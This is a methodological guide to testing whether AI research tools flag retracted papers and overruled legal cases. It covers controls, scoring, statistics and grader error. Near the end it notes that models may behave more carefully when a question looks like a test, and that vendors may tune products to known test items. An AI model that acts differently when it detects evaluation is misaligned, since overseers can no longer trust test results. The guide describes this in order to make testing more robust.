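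The test should include at least as many valid sources as invalid ones, as controls, and some of the valid sources should look suspicious. Examples include a sound paper by an author with many retractions, a trial with a minor correction, a case that a later court overruled only on a point other than the one cited, and an unpublished decision that free databases lack. Tools are most likely to wrongly reject sources like these, so a test with only easy controls would miss those errors.

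Two people should independently confirm each source's status on the day of the test, using PubMed and Crossref for papers and both Shepard's and KeyCite for cases. If they disagree about whether a case still stands on the point in question, the case is too ambiguous to use.

### Asking the questions

The main question should be one that a doctor or lawyer would ask in ordinary work, with no hint that a source may be invalid. Thelwall did not start by asking ChatGPT about retractions "because that's not what a user would do" (The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*). Testers should ask direct questions, such as "Has this paper been retracted?", in a separate session to check whether the tool can find the status when asked.

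Each question needs a new session, with any memory of earlier conversations switched off. Labenbacher and colleagues asked all five questions about a paper in one chat, and the last was why the article "is retracted". That wording tells the tool that the paper was retracted, so the tool could get credit just for agreeing. Asking the same question about valid papers would show how often a tool invents a reason for a retraction that never happened.

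When a question comes with several documents, the tester should vary their order. In Gracia's unlabelled comparison, the four larger models picked whichever version came second in 82 to 95 per cent of cases. If the corrected version had always come second, the models would have appeared very good at recognising it.

Before starting, the tester should write down the items, the scoring rules and the results that would rule out buying the product. Gracia did something similar, and published the failed quality controls and wrong predictions along with the results. Without a written plan, the tester may be tempted to excuse a bad result after seeing it. The record should also include the date, the product version and the full answers, because a later update could change the results.

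### Recording what the tool did

For every answer, the tester should record four outcomes separately:

- **Use:** whether the tool relied on the source to support its answer. Mentioning a retracted trial in order to reject it doesn't count.
- **Flag:** whether the tool clearly stated the problem. "Retracted in 2024" is a flag, while "some limitations" is not.
- **Advice:** whether the recommendation changed when the tester supplied the source.
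- **Lookup:** whether the tool checked the source's status in an outside record.

To measure a change in advice, the tester first has to ask the question several times without supplying a source, because answers vary even when the question stays the same. If the recommendation differs in 10 per cent of these repeats, but in 35 per cent after the tester adds an unmarked retracted trial, the trial accounts for roughly 25 of those 35 percentage points.

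A developer can confirm a lookup in the product's logs. Outsiders may see only the searches that the product displays, but they can often infer the others from the matched sets. If a journal retracted a paper after the model's training ended and the tool correctly flags an unmarked copy, the tool must have found the retraction somewhere else.

| Withdrawn source, marked | Same source, unmarked | Valid source | Likely explanation |
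|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | Used | The tool checks status |
| Flagged | Used | Used | It responds to a visible mark but doesn't look up the status |
| Used | Used | Used | It neither responds to the mark nor looks up the status |
| Flagged | Flagged | Rejected | It distrusts most sources |

A single set could produce any of these patterns by chance, so the explanation should rest on the most common pattern across many sets. Each pattern needs a different fix. A tool that responds only to visible marks needs a connection to a retraction database or citator. A tool that ignores both the mark and the record also needs changes to how it uses the information it receives.

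The correct response also depends on the kind of invalid source. For an invented source, the tool should state that it found no record, without treating every unpublished decision as fake. For a misdescribed source, it should give the actual finding or holding. Test results should therefore include a separate failure rate for each kind of invalid source, and the rate at which the tool rejects valid sources. Suppose a tool rejects all 60 invented cases but relies on 30 of 60 overruled ones. Its average failure rate is 25 per cent, but the rate is zero for invented cases and 50 per cent for overruled ones.

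Failures also differ in severity. Demir and Canbaz propose an average severity score, in which a serious misclassification of a case counts more than a mild one. A hospital could likewise weight a dangerous dose more heavily than an outdated background reference, provided it sets the weights in advance and also publishes the unweighted counts.

When the tester supplies no documents, valid controls also show how often the tool finds a particular paper. Labenbacher and colleagues later added such a control group, and the tools found the intended article in up to 90 per cent of cases. That control used newer versions of the tools, so it doesn't establish how often the original versions would have found valid papers. If a tool retrieves 90 per cent of valid papers but only 10 per cent of similar retracted ones in tests run at the same time, it is probably filtering out retractions.

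### Testing new retractions and overrulings

A tool can pass a test on older retractions and overrulings but still take months to reflect new ones. To measure this delay, the tester collects new ones as they occur and asks the tool about each after 1, 7 and 30 days, each time in a new session with slightly different wording.

On each of those days, the tester should also check whether PubMed, Crossref or the citators show the change. If none of them shows a retraction on day 1, the tool's failure to flag it is understandable. If PubMed shows it by day 7 but the tool gives no warning on day 30, the fault is in the tool or its data supply.

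Retractions are frequent enough to fill such a test quickly, but Supreme Court overrulings are not. The collection used by Zhang and colleagues has 154 pairs for 1954 to 2025, or about two a year. A law firm would have to include state courts and federal appeals courts, as well as decisions that a higher court has reversed or the issuing court has withdrawn. The report should list these separately, since a citator may record a direct reversal faster than an overruling in an unrelated case.

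In an invented example, the tool might flag 6 of 30 new retractions within a day, 18 within a week and 27 within a month. A hospital that knew this could require a manual status check for any recent paper that affects a treatment decision.

### The retraction-aware score

Chauhan proposes a single measure of how often a system relies on retracted papers without warning:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations used as support)

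A tool that never cites a retracted paper to support a claim scores 1. The formula counts only citations that support a claim, so neutral discussion of a retracted paper doesn't lower the score and irrelevant references don't raise it. The same formula would work for overruled cases.

Suppose a tool answers 20 questions with ten supporting citations each, and four of the 200 citations are to retracted papers, with no warning. Its overall score is 1 − 4/200 = 0.98. But if all four appear in the answer to one contested question, that answer scores only 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Averaging the 20 separate scores doesn't reveal the low one, because 19 scores of 1 and one of 0.6 also average 0.98.

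Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the medical literature would often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare. The measure becomes informative on topics where retractions are more common, so the tester should choose some of these topics in advance and report their scores separately.

The formula could make a tool look better than it is in two ways. Adding 30 sound supporting citations to the contested answer would raise its score from 0.6 to 0.9, although the four retracted papers would remain. An answer with no citations scores 1, because Chauhan sets the denominator to at least one. The report should therefore also give the number of unflagged retracted papers and the share of answers with any supporting citations.

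### How many items are enough

A small test leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. ChatGPT 5 handled 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly in Labenbacher's study, or 53 per cent. A standard way to find the true rates p compatible with such a result is to keep every value for which

|8/15 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/15)

The right-hand side is the largest gap that chance would usually produce between the true rate and the result of a 15-item test. The condition holds when p is between about 30 and 75 per cent. The same result could therefore come from a tool that mishandles most retracted papers or from one that handles three-quarters of them correctly. The test would need roughly 100 papers to narrow the margin to about 10 percentage points either way.

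Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. If a tool's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of no failures in 300 items is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. No failures in 300 items is therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. For other sample sizes, the corresponding upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items.

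This limit applies to each kind of invalid source separately. Sixty matched sets contain 300 items, but only 60 are invented sources. Even if the tool accepts none of those 60, its true acceptance rate for invented sources could still be about 5 per cent. Reaching the 1 per cent limit for every kind would take 300 sets. *Legal Research Bench* needed about four lawyer-hours per question. At that rate, 60 sets would take about 240 hours and 300 sets about 1,200, so firms or hospitals may want to share the work.

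Rewording a question doesn't create an independent item either. Results for the same source tend to agree, and statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)c

where m is the number of answers per source and c is the correlation between them. In *Legal Research Bench*, 13 models answered each question with a correlation of 0.40, so the divisor is 5.8, and 5,369 answers carry about as much information as 926 independent ones. If a hospital asked about 60 retracted papers in five wordings each, the same correlation would reduce its 300 answers to about 115. A result of no failures would then limit the rate to about 2.6 per cent.

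The same caution applies to ranking products. In *Legal Research Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 2.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. Opus correctly answered 52 questions that GPT-5.5 missed, while GPT-5.5 correctly answered 39 that Opus missed. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six, so it is weak grounds for choosing between the two models.

### How the results can mislead

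A tool that rejected every source would catch all the invalid ones but would be useless. To guard against this, the test can count a set as passed only if the tool handles all five items correctly. A tool that always rejects, or always accepts, would pass no sets, and one that guessed at random would pass about 3 per cent. The separate rates are still necessary because a failed set doesn't show which items the tool got wrong.

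A result in *LegalCiteBench* may reflect this problem. One task requires the model to check whether a cited case is the right one and supply the correct case if it isn't. A very small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, scored 90.8 out of 100, against 70.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small model scored only 0.06 when it had to retrieve citations from memory, so greater knowledge of case law is unlikely to explain its higher score. Perhaps its usual answer happened to suit the task, or the automated grader was too lenient. In the same study, telling models to admit uncertainty reduced some confident fabrication but didn't make their citations more accurate. A vendor could lower its rate of invented sources this way, so the tester should also count unanswered questions.

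Grading by another language model saves time but adds errors. Drozdov and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's grades with those of three lawyers on 341 requirements. GPT-5.4 agreed with the lawyers' majority verdict 87.4 per cent of the time, while the lawyers agreed with one another 83.4 per cent of the time. That agreement is good enough to compare average scores, but not to detect rare failures. GPT-5.4 failed about a tenth of the requirements that the lawyers passed, so even a perfect tool would appear to make many mistakes. It also passed about a sixth of those that the lawyers failed.

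Those comparisons don't show how well a grader would recognise a retracted paper. A grader with no record of the retraction may accept the citation, just as the tool did. The grader therefore needs an answer key with each source's status. Ordinary software can check whether an answer contains a particular PMID or case number, which leaves fewer judgments to the model. People should review every apparent failure and a random sample of the passes, without knowing which product gave each answer. In Gracia's study, one AI model made nearly all the classifications, which Gracia calls the study's main limitation.

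A model may also be more careful when a question looks like a test. Absurd names, identical wording and a long run of suspicious documents could reveal that it is one. Testers can reduce this risk by using ordinary staff accounts, borrowing the wording of real questions, and spreading the items among routine work over several weeks. They can also check a random sample of answers that staff received in normal use. If invalid sources are much more common in those answers than in comparable test items, the test results are probably too favourable.

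Vendors may tune a product to known test items, so Drozdov and colleagues published only five of their 413 questions. Keeping the questions private gives limited protection when the product runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can record them during the test. Testing with recent retractions and overrulings is a better safeguard, since nobody could have prepared for them before they happened. If a product improves equally on old and new items, the vendor has probably fixed the status check, but if it improves only on old items, the vendor may only have blocked the sources in the previous test.
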